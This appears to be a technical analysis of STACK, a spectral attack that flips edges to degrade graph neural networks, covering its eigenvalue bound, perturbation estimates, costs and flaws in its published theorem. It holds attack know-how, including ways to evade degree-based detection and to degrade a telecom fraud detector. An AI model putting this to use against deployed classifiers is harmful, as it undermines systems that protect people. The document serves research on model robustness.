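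The path's eigenvalues are 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23. Their squares add up to 1.611, the square root of which is 1.269. Deleting 1–2 changes the eigenvalues to 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.17, with a sum of squares of 2.278 and a root of 1.509, so L2 is 0.240. The same calculation for the other flips, with $k=1$ and the GCN's filter, gives:

| Flip | Sum of squared eigenvalues after the flip | Spectral bound (L2) | Filter change (L1) |
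|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 1–2 | 2.278 | 0.240 | 0.789 |
| Delete 2–3 | 2.000 | 0.145 | 0.558 |
| Add 1–4 | 1.333 | 0.115 | 0.548 |
| Add 1–3 | 1.340 | 0.112 | 0.472 |

The bound is only a fifth to a third of the filter change, but it ranks the flips in the same order, and the search uses only the ranking. The order is also the same with $k=2$. For very large $k$, the $k$th power of every eigenvalue strictly between −1 and 1 approaches 0, which leaves one eigenvalue of 1 for each connected piece of the graph. L2 is then the difference between the square roots of the number of pieces before and after the flip, which is 0.41 for either deletion on the path and 0 for either addition.

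Xu and colleagues compared L1 and L2 on three real networks, using approximate eigenvalues for L2. The correlation was 0.89 on Cora-ML, 0.91 on Citeseer and 0.85 on Polblogs, and the rank correlations were slightly higher, at 0.91 to 0.93. They don't say which alterations they compared. If some used more flips than others, that alone would account for part of the correlation, since both tend to grow with the number of flips.

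### With k = 1, degrees are enough

For $k=1$, there is a shortcut that the paper does not mention. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the GCN's filter equals the sum of its squared entries, and each non-zero entry is $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$. Therefore

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}}{d_id_j}$$

On the path, the four self-loops contribute 1/4, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/4. The three edges contribute 1/6, 1/9 and 1/6, each counted twice because it appears on both sides of the diagonal. The total is 1.611, the same as before, but computed without eigenvalues.

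A flip changes only the terms that involve its two endpoints. Let $r_p$ be the sum of $1/d_j$ over the neighbours of node $p$, not counting $p$ itself. Adding an edge between $p$ and $q$ changes the total by

$$g(p)+g(q)+\frac{2}{(d_p+1)(d_q+1)},\qquad g(p)=\frac1{(d_p+1)^2}-\frac1{d_p^2}-\frac{2r_p}{d_p(d_p+1)}$$

Adding the edge 1–4 lowers the total from 1.611 to 1.333, because each endpoint contributes −0.25 and the new edge contributes 0.222. A similar formula covers deletions. An attacker who stores $r_p$ for every node can score any flip in a few operations, however large the graph.

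With $k=1$, the filter change L1 for a single flip also depends only on the endpoints' degrees and on $r_p$ and $r_q$. After several flips, the attacker must keep track of the entries that have already changed, but these all lie in the rows and columns of the altered nodes. Neither score therefore needs an eigenvalue decomposition at $k=1$, the setting that Xu and colleagues used throughout, so the bound doesn't save one. Eigenvalues are more useful at larger $k$, because the powers of $S$ fill up with non-zero entries, while raising a known eigenvalue to a higher power is trivial. STACK tracks the eigenvalues approximately after each flip, even with $k=1$.

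A direct search on L1 with whole edges would also have shown how much of STACK's advantage over the projected gradient method comes from the bound and how much from the search.

The formula also explains why STACK favours low-degree nodes, because their edges have the largest entries, as with the filter change. Xu and colleagues' preprint instead explains this preference with an inequality, which states that each eigenvalue of the altered filter is at most the corresponding eigenvalue of $A'$ divided by the smallest degree in the graph. This is wrong for negative eigenvalues. On the path itself, the lowest eigenvalue of the filter is −0.23, which is greater than the lowest eigenvalue of $A$ divided by the smallest degree, −0.31. The inequality holds for absolute values, but the smallest degree in the graph is little help in choosing which edge to flip.

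The degrees of the two endpoints are not enough either, because $r_p$ also depends on their neighbours' degrees. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, STACK lowered the GCN's macro-F1 by 5.27%. Choosing the pairs with the smallest total degree lowered it by 2.27%, random flips by 1.97%, and choosing the pairs with the largest total degree by 1.12%.

### A lower bound, not a convex relaxation

L2 is a surrogate objective that bounds L1 from below. Xu and colleagues call the step from L1 to L2 a relaxation, which can mislead because the attacker still chooses whole edges under the same budget, so the set of options is no more convex than before.

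Relaxing a maximisation problem normally makes it more permissive, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the true one, as in Ghosh and Boyd's program. The maximum of L2, by contrast, can never exceed the maximum of L1. An attacker who finds a flip with an L2 of 0.240 knows that it changes the GCN's filter by at least that much, but not how much more another flip could change it.

Allowing fractional edges would not make L2 easy to maximise either, because L2 can be convex along a deletion and concave along an addition. If two nodes are joined by a single edge, deleting half of it gives 13% of the L2 of deleting all of it. If the two nodes are separate, adding half an edge gives 87% of the L2 of adding a whole one. L1 is also convex along the deletion and concave along the addition, but it is closer to linear, with a third for the half deletion and two thirds for the half addition.

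### Which filters the proof covers

The proof in the preprint sets α to 1/2, which makes $S$ symmetric. The theorem Xu and colleagues published gives the bound for L1 without restricting α, although they add after it that the inequality also holds for any symmetric matrices. Symmetry matters because the squared Frobenius norm of a non-symmetric matrix can exceed the sum of its squared eigenvalues. For the random-walk matrix of the path, the squared entries add up to 1.667, while the squared eigenvalues still add up to 1.611. The reverse triangle inequality then compares two norms that exceed their eigenvalue sums by different amounts, so L2 is no longer the right-hand side.

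L2 stays below the filter change for both matrices on the path, but not on every graph. One counterexample is a network of 201 hubs and 10,050 ordinary nodes. Each hub has edges to 1,000 ordinary nodes, and each ordinary node has edges to 20 hubs, which makes 201,000 edges. A budget of 10% of the edges, as in Xu and colleagues' node-classification tests, is exactly enough to join every hub to every other. With $k=1$, this attack has an L2 of 0.249. The GCN's filter changes by 0.416, as the theorem requires, but the random-walk matrix changes by only 0.183, which is less than L2, so the published theorem is false for α = 1.

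The two filters react differently because each row of the random-walk matrix is divided by the degree of its own node. The new edges therefore change only the hubs' rows, whose entries are very small. In the GCN's filter, a hub's higher degree also shrinks the larger entries in its low-degree neighbours' rows.

This weakens the main argument for L2. The attacker no longer has to choose α, because L2 does not depend on it, but a high L2 guarantees a large filter change only for the symmetric filter, and is a rule of thumb for a random-walk model.

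### What the bound cannot see

Renumbering the nodes leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage. But it also means that L2, like SPAC's spectral distance, can miss changes that matter to an attacker. Deleting edge 1–2 and adding edge 1–4 only reorders the path, so it scores 0 for every $k$, although with $k=1$ it changes the filter more than any single flip does.

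The difference does affect models that classify nodes. In the earlier example, where $XW$ holds the values 2, 2, 2 and −3, all four outputs had the correct sign before the attack. After it, node 1 has −0.5 and node 4 has 0.33, so an attack with the lowest possible L2 has made half of the outputs wrong.

For a model that classifies whole graphs, the same rewiring may be harmless. Such a model typically adds up or averages the vectors of all the nodes, so it doesn't matter which node is in which position. If the nodes have no features, the two paths are the same input and must get the same prediction, so an L2 of 0 is the right score. If the nodes have features, part of the problem returns, because the features stay with their nodes when the edges move. In the example, the average output falls from 0.96 to 0.54. The two sets of protein graphs that Xu and colleagues used have three features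 per node.

With $k=1$, the blind spot extends well beyond exact reorderings. Suppose the attacker replaces the edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. No degree changes, and the sum of squared eigenvalues changes by

$$2\left(\frac1{d_a}-\frac1{d_c}\right)\left(\frac1{d_d}-\frac1{d_b}\right)$$

This is 0 whenever $a$ and $c$ have the same degree, or $b$ and $d$ do. Citation networks allow many such swaps because many papers have the same small number of links. One such swap can split a ring of six nodes into two separate triangles. L1 is then 0.94 and L2 is 0, so the bound does not reflect even this split, although with $k=2$ it would be 0.23. The swaps are also hard to detect from degrees, and would pass the degree-distribution test of Zügner and colleagues.

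L2 also discourages attackers from mixing additions with deletions, the combination DICE relies on. On the path, both deletions raise the sum of squared eigenvalues and both additions lower it. The same happens with $k=1$ on any graph whose nodes all have the same degree. An addition therefore tends to cancel the effect of an earlier deletion on L2, even if the two flips reinforce each other in the filter.

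The bound fits more naturally as a supplement to an attack on a chosen node. Xu and colleagues added a multiple of L2 to Nettack's objective and attacked 30 nodes in each of three networks. The victim's confidence in the correct class fell by 59.75% on Cora-ML, compared with 55.70% for Nettack alone, and by 65.58% on Citeseer, compared with 63.41%. On Polblogs the difference was only 0.24 points. The number of misclassified nodes rose by one out of 30 on both Cora-ML (53% to 57%) and Citeseer (60% to 63%), and did not change on Polblogs.

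### A tighter bound that ranks worse

L2 discards information by reducing each list of eigenvalues to a single number before comparing them. The Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, a standard result about symmetric matrices, compares the lists entry by entry. With both lists in decreasing order and $k=1$, it says that

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i)^2}\ \le\ \|S'-S\|_F$$

The left-hand side is at least L2, by the reverse triangle inequality applied to the two lists. Lin and colleagues' spectral distance has the same form but leaves out the self-loops.

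For adding 1–4 to the path, the Hoffman–Wielandt bound is 0.442, which is much closer to the filter change of 0.548 than L2's 0.115. But the bound is 0.434 for deleting 1–2, 0.392 for deleting 2–3 and 0.248 for adding 1–3, so adding 1–4 ranks first, whereas deleting 1–2 changes the filter most by a wide margin. An attacker with one flip would do better with L2, although it is the looser bound. These four flips on one small graph show that a tighter bound doesn't always lead to better flips, but they can't establish which bound ranks flips better in general.

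The Hoffman–Wielandt bound does detect the swap that cuts the ring into two triangles, which it scores at 0.82. It still scores the rewired path at 0, as must any score computed from eigenvalues alone. At $k=1$, it also can't be computed from the degrees alone, because it depends on the individual eigenvalues and not just the sum of their squares.

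## How are edges chosen without recomputing every eigenvalue?

Computing the spectral bound, L2, exactly requires the eigenvalues of each altered graph the attacker considers. On Cora-ML, STACK makes about 800 flips and compares up to 20,000 candidates for each, so an exact search would solve up to about 16 million eigenvalue problems. STACK instead uses eigenvectors it already has to estimate how much a flip changes each eigenvalue.

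### Estimating the effect of one flip

Start from $Au=\lambda Du$, with each eigenvector scaled so that $u^{\top}Du=1$. A flip changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $D$ by $\Delta D$, and the eigenvalue and eigenvector shift in response:

$$(A+\Delta A)(u+\Delta u)=(\lambda+\Delta\lambda)(D+\Delta D)(u+\Delta u)$$

Now multiply out and drop every product of two or more changes, on the assumption that all the changes are small. Multiplying what remains by $u^{\top}$ from the left cancels the terms in $\Delta u$, because $A$ is symmetric, and leaves

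$$\Delta\lambda\approx u^{\top}(\Delta A-\lambda\,\Delta D)\,u$$

This is a standard result of perturbation theory, the study of how eigenvalues respond to small changes in a matrix. Flipping the pair {p, q} changes two entries of $A$ and two of $D$, all by the same amount $\Delta A_{pq}$, which is +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The estimate therefore becomes

$$\lambda'\approx\lambda+\Delta A_{pq}\left(2u_pu_q-\lambda(u_p^2+u_q^2)\right)$$

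The first term in the brackets comes from the edge itself, and its sign depends on whether the eigenvector has the same sign at both nodes. The second comes from the change in the two nodes' degrees. Updating each eigenvalue takes only a few operations because the formula uses just two entries of its eigenvector.

On the four-node path, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.167 is proportional to (3, −2, −2, 3). After scaling, its squared entries at nodes 1 and 4 are both 0.15. Adding the edge 1–4 should then raise the eigenvalue by 2 × 0.15 − 0.167 × 0.30 = 0.25, to 0.417. The four eigenvalues, originally 1, 0.729, 0.167 and −0.229, compare as follows:

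| Before | Estimate after adding 1–4 | True value after adding 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.729 | 0.071 | 0.333 |
| 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| −0.229 | −0.321 | −0.333 |

With $k=1$, the estimated L2 is 0.137 and the true L2 is 0.115. These are closer than the errors in the individual eigenvalues would suggest, because one eigenvalue is estimated too low and another too high.

### When a whole flip is too large

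The formula is really a slope. It gives the rate at which each eigenvalue moves as the attacker begins to add or remove a fraction of an edge, and extends that rate to the whole edge. It therefore brings back the distortion that fractional edges cause at low-degree nodes, even though STACK itself makes only whole flips. On the path, the estimate ranks the flips in exactly the wrong order:

| Flip | Estimated L2 | True L2 |
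|---|---|---|
| Delete 1–2 | 0.032 | 0.240 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Add 1–4 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| Add 1–3 | 0.195 | 0.112 |

The path is an extreme case, since one flip changes a third of its edges. In a large graph, most eigenvectors spread over many nodes, so their entries at p and q are small. Their eigenvalues therefore shift only slightly, and the error in estimating each shift is also small. The estimate is also more accurate for nodes of higher degree. Adding an edge to a node of degree $d$ changes its diagonal entry in the filter from $1/d$ to $1/(d+1)$, which a linear approximation estimates as $1/d-1/d^2$. For a node of degree 2, this gives 0.25 instead of the true 0.33, but for a node of degree 20 it gives 0.0475 instead of 0.0476.

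However, L2 adds up contributions from all the eigenvalues, and a larger graph has more of them, so the error in each eigenvalue can shrink without the total error shrinking. This happens in a ring of 1,000 nodes, where the first-order estimate can be checked for $k=1$ because the degree formula gives the exact change in the sum of squared eigenvalues. Deleting an edge raises the sum by 0.28, but the estimate predicts a rise of less than 0.001. Adding an edge between two distant nodes lowers the sum by 0.19, but the estimate predicts a fall of 0.44. The deletion has the higher L2, but an attacker relying on the estimate would choose the addition.

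Higher degrees don't remove this error either. In a large graph where every node has the same high degree $d$, a deletion raises the sum by about $2/d^2$ and an addition lowers it by about $2/d^2$. The estimated change is typically close to 0 for the deletion and a decrease of about $4/d^2$ for the addition. The estimate omits roughly the squared filter change, the quantity L2 is supposed to stand in for. At $k=1$ an attacker would do better to use the exact degree formula.

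### The attack on DeepWalk

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, had already used the estimate to choose edge flips. Their target was DeepWalk, the random-walk method that learns a vector for each node. An attacker cannot take a gradient through the random sampling of walks, so they relied on an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a fixed matrix. Apart from an element-by-element logarithm, that matrix is

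$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}}{Tb}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\right)D^{-1}$$

where $P=D^{-1}A$ holds the probabilities of a random walk's next step and vol is the sum of all degrees. $T$ is the number of steps within which DeepWalk counts two nodes as appearing together, and $b$ is a training setting. DeepWalk's vectors, with $K$ numbers per node, correspond to the best approximation of the matrix that uses only $K$ patterns. The error of that approximation is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. (For a symmetric matrix such as this one, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.) The attack tries to make this error as large as possible, so that no set of short vectors can describe the altered graph well. GF-Attack later used a similar low-rank argument.

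Two simplifications make the error quick to estimate. Bojchevski and Günnemann drop the logarithm, because there was no known way to calculate how a change in the eigenvalues affects it. They then leave out the constant in front of the remaining matrix and replace each of the matrix's singular values with an upper bound, $|\sum_r\lambda^r|$ divided by the smallest degree in the graph. Here λ is an eigenvalue of $Au=\lambda Du$, so the first-order formula applies.

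The choice of this equation matters because a flip adds ±1 to a few entries of $A$ and $D$, and such additive changes are easy to treat with the theory. In the normalised matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, the same flip rescales whole rows and columns.

The attacker scores every candidate once on the original graph and makes the highest-scoring flips. For deletions, the candidates are all existing edges except one random edge per node, which the attacker protects to avoid isolating the node. For additions, the attacker draws 20,000 unconnected pairs at random. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that additions worked better when the attacker inserted more random edges than the budget allows, then used the score to delete the excess. They don't explain why, but it may be because the deletion scores take the other new edges into account.

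The attack assumes full knowledge of the victim model, but its flips also harmed other models. When it deleted 500 edges of Cora, 6.3% of the total, the F1 score fell by 5.2% for DeepWalk, 9.0% for label propagation and 2.3% for a GCN. Deleting 500 edges by eigenvector centrality, a measure of how well connected an edge's surroundings are, lowered the scores by 0.7%, 2.7% and 0.6%. The GCN results are erratic, though. With only 250 deletions, the centrality rule lowered the GCN's score more than the attack did (6.3% against 3.3%), and both lowered it more than they did with 500.

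### Why flips have to be scored together

Flips interact in L2 as they do in the filter change. On the path, the true scores for deleting 1–2 and deleting 2–3 sum to 0.385, but the two deletions together score 0.463. The first deletion lowers node 2's degree from 3 to 2, so the entries for its remaining edge grow and deleting that edge has a greater effect. Flips can also cancel out, as when deleting 1–2 and adding 1–4 only reorders the path.

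An attacker who scores every flip on the original graph misses both effects. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of the DeepWalk attack and GF-Attack. STACK therefore rescores its candidates after every flip. It is still greedy, so it accounts for the flips it has already made but not for later ones. A flip that is valuable only in combination with another may never rank first.

### STACK step by step

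The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph exactly, and draw 20,000 candidate pairs at random.
2. For each candidate, estimate all the eigenvalues after that flip and calculate L2 from them.
3. Make the flip with the highest L2 and remove it from the candidates.
4. Update the eigenvalues with the first-order formula and the eigenvectors with one step of power iteration.
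5. Check whether the updated eigenvectors are still close to orthogonal (defined below). If not, compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors exactly again, which Xu and colleagues call a restart.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The eigenvectors need updating because the next round of estimates depends on them. Perturbation theory also gives a formula for this, but it is slow because it combines each eigenvector with all the others. It also divides by the differences between their eigenvalues, so it fails when two eigenvalues are equal.

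Power iteration is a method of finding an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result. STACK does this just once per flip. It multiplies the old eigenvector by the new random-walk matrix and divides by the size of the eigenvalue:

$$u'\approx\frac{(D')^{-1}A'u}{|\lambda|}\qquad(\lambda\neq0)$$

If λ is 0, it rescales the product to length 1 instead. If λ is not 0, the multiplication changes only the entries at p and q, except that a negative λ also reverses the whole vector. The reversal makes no difference, since an eigenvector can point either way.

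One step of power iteration may not improve the eigenvector estimate. When the attacker adds 1–4 to the path, the step changes the eigenvector from (3, −2, −2, 3) to (8, −2, −2, 8), but the correct one is proportional to (1, −1, −1, 1). The ratio between the outer and inner entries should have fallen from 1.5 to 1 but rose to 4. This happens because the step divides by the eigenvalue, 0.167, which multiplies the changed entries by six. An eigenvalue of 0.01 would multiply them by a hundred. Power iteration also tends to pull every vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the vectors can become too similar over many flips.

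The check in step 5 looks for this. Exact eigenvectors, scaled as above, satisfy $u_i^{\top}D'u_j=0$ for every pair $i\neq j$, which is the sense in which they are orthogonal. STACK calculates the average size of these products,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|u_i^{\top}D'u_j\right|$$

and restarts when ε exceeds 0.03. After adding 1–4 to the path, ε is 0.11, so STACK would recompute everything exactly. In the preprint's tests on Cora-ML, Xu and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.03 or less worked best. A lower threshold means more frequent restarts.

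The check can miss errors, because vectors may be orthogonal without being eigenvectors. If STACK did not update its eigenvectors after the first flip on Cora-ML, they would all be out of date, but ε would still be below 0.001, since the flip changes only two of the 2,810 degrees. A more direct check would compare $A'u$ with $\lambda D'u$, which are equal only when λ and $u$ solve the altered graph's equation.

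Bojchevski and Günnemann report that occasionally recomputing the exact eigenvalues did not improve their attack on DeepWalk, but Xu and colleagues found that it helped STACK in most of their tests of damage. These results are compatible because STACK's updated eigenvectors accumulate errors from one flip to the next, whereas the DeepWalk attack works from a single exact solution.

### What the random candidates leave out

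The 20,000 candidates are only about 0.5% of the node pairs in Cora-ML. With a budget of 10% of the edges, STACK flips about 4% of its candidates. If it could choose from every pair, it would flip only the top 0.02%, so sampling makes it accept flips with much lower scores.

Limiting the search to a set of candidates seems to weaken the attack only a little. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 10,000 to 50,000 when attacking a GCN on Citeseer, and the damage hardly changed, although it was slightly greater with 50,000. Perhaps many pairs of low-degree nodes are about equally useful. Alternatively, L2 may not distinguish well between good flips and very good ones, in which case more candidates would not help.

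How STACK samples candidate pairs may also determine whether it adds or deletes edges. If it draws pairs uniformly, only about 40 of the 20,000 candidates on Cora-ML are existing edges, so nearly all its flips must be additions. The estimate's bias against deletions would then do little harm, because STACK would mostly be comparing additions with other additions. The paper says STACK samples as Bojchevski and Günnemann did, but they drew random pairs only for additions and considered nearly every edge for deletion. With their candidates, the bias could make STACK choose additions over deletions with a higher true L2.

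### Testing the approximations

Bojchevski and Günnemann compared estimated and exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips on Cora. The differences were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This is a weak test because the flips hardly move the eigenvalues, so an estimate of no change would also have looked accurate. In a graph of 2,810 nodes, a flip with a filter change of 0.5 moves them by at most 0.0004 on average. A useful test would compare the error with the size of the shift.

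In their other, more informative test, they compared the final score with DeepWalk's actual loss, including the logarithm, for 20,000 random candidate flips. The correlation was 0.90 when each node was represented by 32 numbers, compared with only 0.11 for a gradient-based version of their attack. This suggests that the score orders flips well overall for DeepWalk despite its simplifications, but it does not establish the same for L2.

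Xu and colleagues tested STACK's estimates on four kinds of random graph, each with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of about 10. One kind joins each pair of nodes independently with equal probability, and another rewires a few edges of a ring-like lattice. In the other two, new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, and one of these also favours triangles. The team made 10 flips in each graph, compared the estimated eigenvalues with the true ones and averaged the results over 100 repeats. When STACK used restarts, the plot of estimated against true eigenvalues was close to a straight line. Without restarts, it tended to overestimate the changes.

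The test supports restarting, as expected, since each restart resets the error to zero. It is also much milder than an actual attack, because ten flips amount to about 0.2% of the edges in these graphs, compared with 10% in the node-classification experiments. The degrees are also more favourable, since Citeseer's nodes average fewer than four neighbours and Cora-ML's fewer than six.

On the three real networks, the correlations between the filter change and L2 are all around 0.9. They cover the whole chain of approximations, because Xu and colleagues calculated L2 from estimated eigenvalues. The rank correlations are safer to rely on than the Pearson correlations. The preprint defines both quantities as squares, unlike the published paper, but reports exactly the same numbers. Squaring leaves ranks unchanged but normally alters a Pearson correlation, so it is unclear which definition the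 Pearson figures belong to.

The correlation of about 0.9 describes all the alterations that Xu and colleagues compared, but the attack uses only those with the highest scores. These tend to involve low-degree nodes, where extending a slope to a whole flip is least accurate. The estimate could therefore be good at separating useful flips from useless ones and still be poor at picking the best. A correlation of 0.9 would be good enough if it held equally for all flips. For example, if true and estimated scores followed a joint normal distribution and the attacker took the top 4% by estimated score, the chosen flips would average 90% as far above the mean as the true top 4%.

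One could settle this by calculating the exact filter change from the flips STACK chose and comparing it with the best that a direct search on L1 could find from the same candidates.

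## What does the search cost, and how large a graph can it handle?

A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, each of which is a possible flip. The table shows how quickly this number and related quantities grow. The memory figures assume four bytes per number. The telecom network is the largest graph that Xu and colleagues attacked. They built it from China Telecom call logs, and it has 34,210 users and 187,845 edges. The task on this graph is to spot fraudsters.

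| | Cora-ML | Telecom network | A million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,810 | 34,210 | 1,000,000 |
| Possible flips | 3.9 million | 585 million | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory for one fraction per flip | 16 MB | 2.3 GB | 2 TB |
| Memory for all eigenvectors | 32 MB | 4.7 GB | 4 TB |
| Cube of the number of nodes | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |

### A fraction for every pair

In practice, the continuous relaxation needs much more memory than the third row gives, because the attacker must also store gradients and intermediate results. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report that the full adjacency matrix for PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers, takes 1.56 GB, but an attack that uses it takes about 20 GB. At the same ratio, the telecom network would need about 60 GB, and a graph with a million nodes about 50 TB. Xu and colleagues ran the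 projected gradient method on the telecom network. The machine described in their preprint has 252 GB of main memory but only 12 GB on its graphics card, so by this estimate the attack would have fitted only in main memory.

Storing only the existing edges would save nearly all of this memory, but then the attacker gets no gradient for absent edges. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes this trade-off for GradArgmax, a gradient attack by Dai and colleagues. With a sparse matrix, the attack's memory use grows with the number of edges, but it can only delete edges. It needs the full matrix to add them.

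### One block of pairs at a time

Geisler and colleagues' attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), avoids the full matrix by working on a random block of pairs. It stores fractions only for the pairs in the block, all starting at 0. In each iteration it computes the gradient for these fractions, takes a step and projects back onto the budget. It then replaces every pair whose fraction is 0 with a new random pair. If more than half the block still has positive fractions, it also drops the pairs with the lowest fractions, so that half the block is replaced. After a set number of iterations it stops replacing pairs, refines the remaining fractions and rounds them.

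The extra memory depends on the size of the block, not the total number of pairs. A block of a million pairs takes about 20 MB to store two node numbers and a fraction for each pair. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block straight away, so its block can be smaller than the budget.

The drawback is that the attack can leave most pairs of nodes untested. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used PRBCD on arXiv, a citation network of 169,000 papers, with a block of a million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement. Even if every round had replaced the whole block, the search would have covered at most 1.4% of the 14 billion pairs, so it can succeed only if good flips are plentiful.

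On small graphs, PRBCD seems to be as effective as the full projected gradient method. With flips equal to 10% of the edges of Cora-ML, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the full method lowered it to 66.2%. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running more rounds could make up for a small block. They give no guarantee of how close the result comes to the best possible attack.

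PRBCD's block method doesn't require a model, although the published attack is white-box and maximises a model's loss. With $k=1$, the altered filter has non-zero entries only for the existing edges and the pairs in the block, so computing the filter change and its gradient takes little compute. For larger $k$, the attacker can estimate the squared filter change by applying the original and altered filters to columns of random numbers and averaging the squared differences, whose expected value is the squared filter change.

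The starting fractions would have to be above 0, because from 0 the search would stall at the first step, as Prob-PGD's does. Even after that step, with $k=1$ a new pair would have a non-zero gradient only if one of its nodes, or a neighbour of one of them, was already part of a fractional flip, so the search would spread outwards from its first flips without considering pairs elsewhere in the graph. Giving every new pair a small positive fraction would solve this.

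### What STACK's estimates save

STACK's running time depends on how it computes eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Xu and colleagues put an exact eigenvalue decomposition at $O(n^3)$ operations. Estimating one eigenvalue after a flip takes $O(1)$. Updating one eigenvector takes $O(n)$ with their single step of power iteration, compared with $O(n^2)$ with the formula from perturbation theory. Since there are $n$ eigenvectors, updating all of them with that formula would take $O(n^3)$ operations per flip, the same order as a new decomposition.

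STACK makes about 44 billion eigenvalue estimates on Cora-ML, for 798 flips with up to 20,000 candidates per flip and 2,810 eigenvalues per candidate. These would take about 45 seconds at roughly ten operations per estimate and ten billion operations a second. Computing an exact decomposition for every candidate instead would take at least 400 days.

Sampling the candidates saves much less work than the estimates do. Scoring all 3.9 million pairs before each flip would take about 200 times as much work, or two and a half hours at the same speed. An attacker with a single target network could easily wait that long.

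Two variants of STACK that use less computation show how much the extra computation helps. The first scores every candidate flip once on the clean graph and makes the highest-scoring flips. It takes 56 million estimates and lowered the GCN's macro-F1 on Cora-ML by 4.03%. The second rescores the candidates after each flip, which takes nearly 800 times as many estimates, and lowered macro-F1 by 5.02%. Full STACK adds restarts and lowered it by 5.27%. Restarts did not help with half the budget (4.30% with them, 4.43% without), but they made more difference with a budget of 15% (6.40% against 5.77%), as one would expect if errors accumulate from flip to flip.

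For small graphs, the estimates are unnecessary. An average graph in the Proteins dataset has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so a budget of 20% allows about 15 flips. Trying all 741 pairs with an exact decomposition before each flip would require about 11,000 decompositions of tiny matrices, which would take on the order of a second. This would have removed the approximation error from this part of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

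### The cost of checking for errors

Xu and colleagues say that restarting only when the error grows too large reduces the time complexity. That depends on how one does the orthogonality check after each flip. The check needs the product $u_i^{\top}D'u_j$ for every pair of eigenvectors, and computing these products directly takes about $n^3$ multiplications, so the check is then cubic, like the decomposition it is supposed to avoid.

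On Cora-ML, this check would take 1.8 × 10¹³ multiplications over the whole attack, about 40 times the work of scoring the candidates. Computers multiply matrices efficiently, so the check would be faster than computing a new decomposition each time, but only by a constant factor.

There is a cheaper way. Let $r_v$ be the list of all the eigenvectors' entries at node $v$. The table of products is then

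$$U^{\top}DU=\sum_v d_v\,r_v r_v^{\top}$$

Flipping the pair $\{p,q\}$ changes only two degrees, and one step of power iteration changes the eigenvectors only at $p$ and $q$ (apart from sign reversals, which the attacker can skip). Only two terms of the sum therefore change. The attacker can subtract the old terms, add the new ones and rescale, which takes about $4n^2$ multiplications. On Cora-ML that is 700 times less work than computing the products from scratch. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of exactly 0 need separate treatment, because STACK replaces them completely. The published paper doesn't report running times or the number of restarts, so it is unclear how much computation the check took in practice.

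Memory limits the size of the graph more than time does. STACK stores every eigenvector, which takes $n^2$ numbers, twice as many as the continuous relaxation needs for its fractions. A million nodes would need 4 TB. Tracking only a few hundred eigenvalues, as SPAC-approx does, would reduce this to less than 1 GB, although SPAC-approx itself still stores a fraction for every pair of nodes. This approximation would suit L2 at larger $k$, where eigenvalues near 0 contribute almost nothing, but at $k=1$ the many mid-sized eigenvalues make up a large part of the sum.

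### A puzzle in the telecom results

The telecom results are surprising given the reported number of sampled candidates. A budget of 10% of the edges allows 18,784 flips, and Xu and colleagues state that they used 20,000 random candidates throughout. STACK would then have flipped 94% of its candidates, so the score would have had little effect on which flips it chose. Yet STACK lowered the GCN's macro-F1 by 4.24%, compared with 1.90% for random flips. It also did better than its variant that scores each candidate only once (3.03%), although any two selections of this size from the same candidates would share at least 93% of their flips.

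Either the settings for this network differed from those stated, or STACK drew its candidates from a different pool than the random baseline did. Xu and colleagues' public code comes with the three smaller networks but not this one, so outsiders cannot easily find out which. Until someone does, the result is poor evidence that STACK's method of choosing flips works on larger graphs.

A fixed number of candidates cannot be enough when the budget grows with the graph. STACK also draws its candidates only once, at the start. It could instead replace low-scoring candidates after each flip, as PRBCD does with the pairs in its block, and so search far more of the graph with little extra computation.

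### Searching every pair by degree

At $k=1$, the degree formula replaces the eigenvalues, and an attacker can also avoid sampling. In that formula, an added edge contributes $g(p)+g(q)$ plus a term that depends only on the two nodes' degrees. Among nodes of the same degree, the best choice is therefore one with the highest $g$ if the attacker wants to raise the sum, or the lowest if the attacker wants to lower it, so the attacker can try every pair of degrees instead of every pair of nodes. If the best two nodes already share an edge, the next best take their place.

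In a graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and a self-loop at every node, the number of pairs of degrees is at most the sum of all the degrees, $n+2m$. This is because a graph with $D$ different degrees has $D(D+1)/2$ pairs, counting pairs of equal degrees, and its degrees must add up to at least $1+2+\dots+D = D(D+1)/2$. The limit is 18,772 for Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, and 409,900 instead of 585 million for the telecom network. Deletions add one comparison per existing edge.

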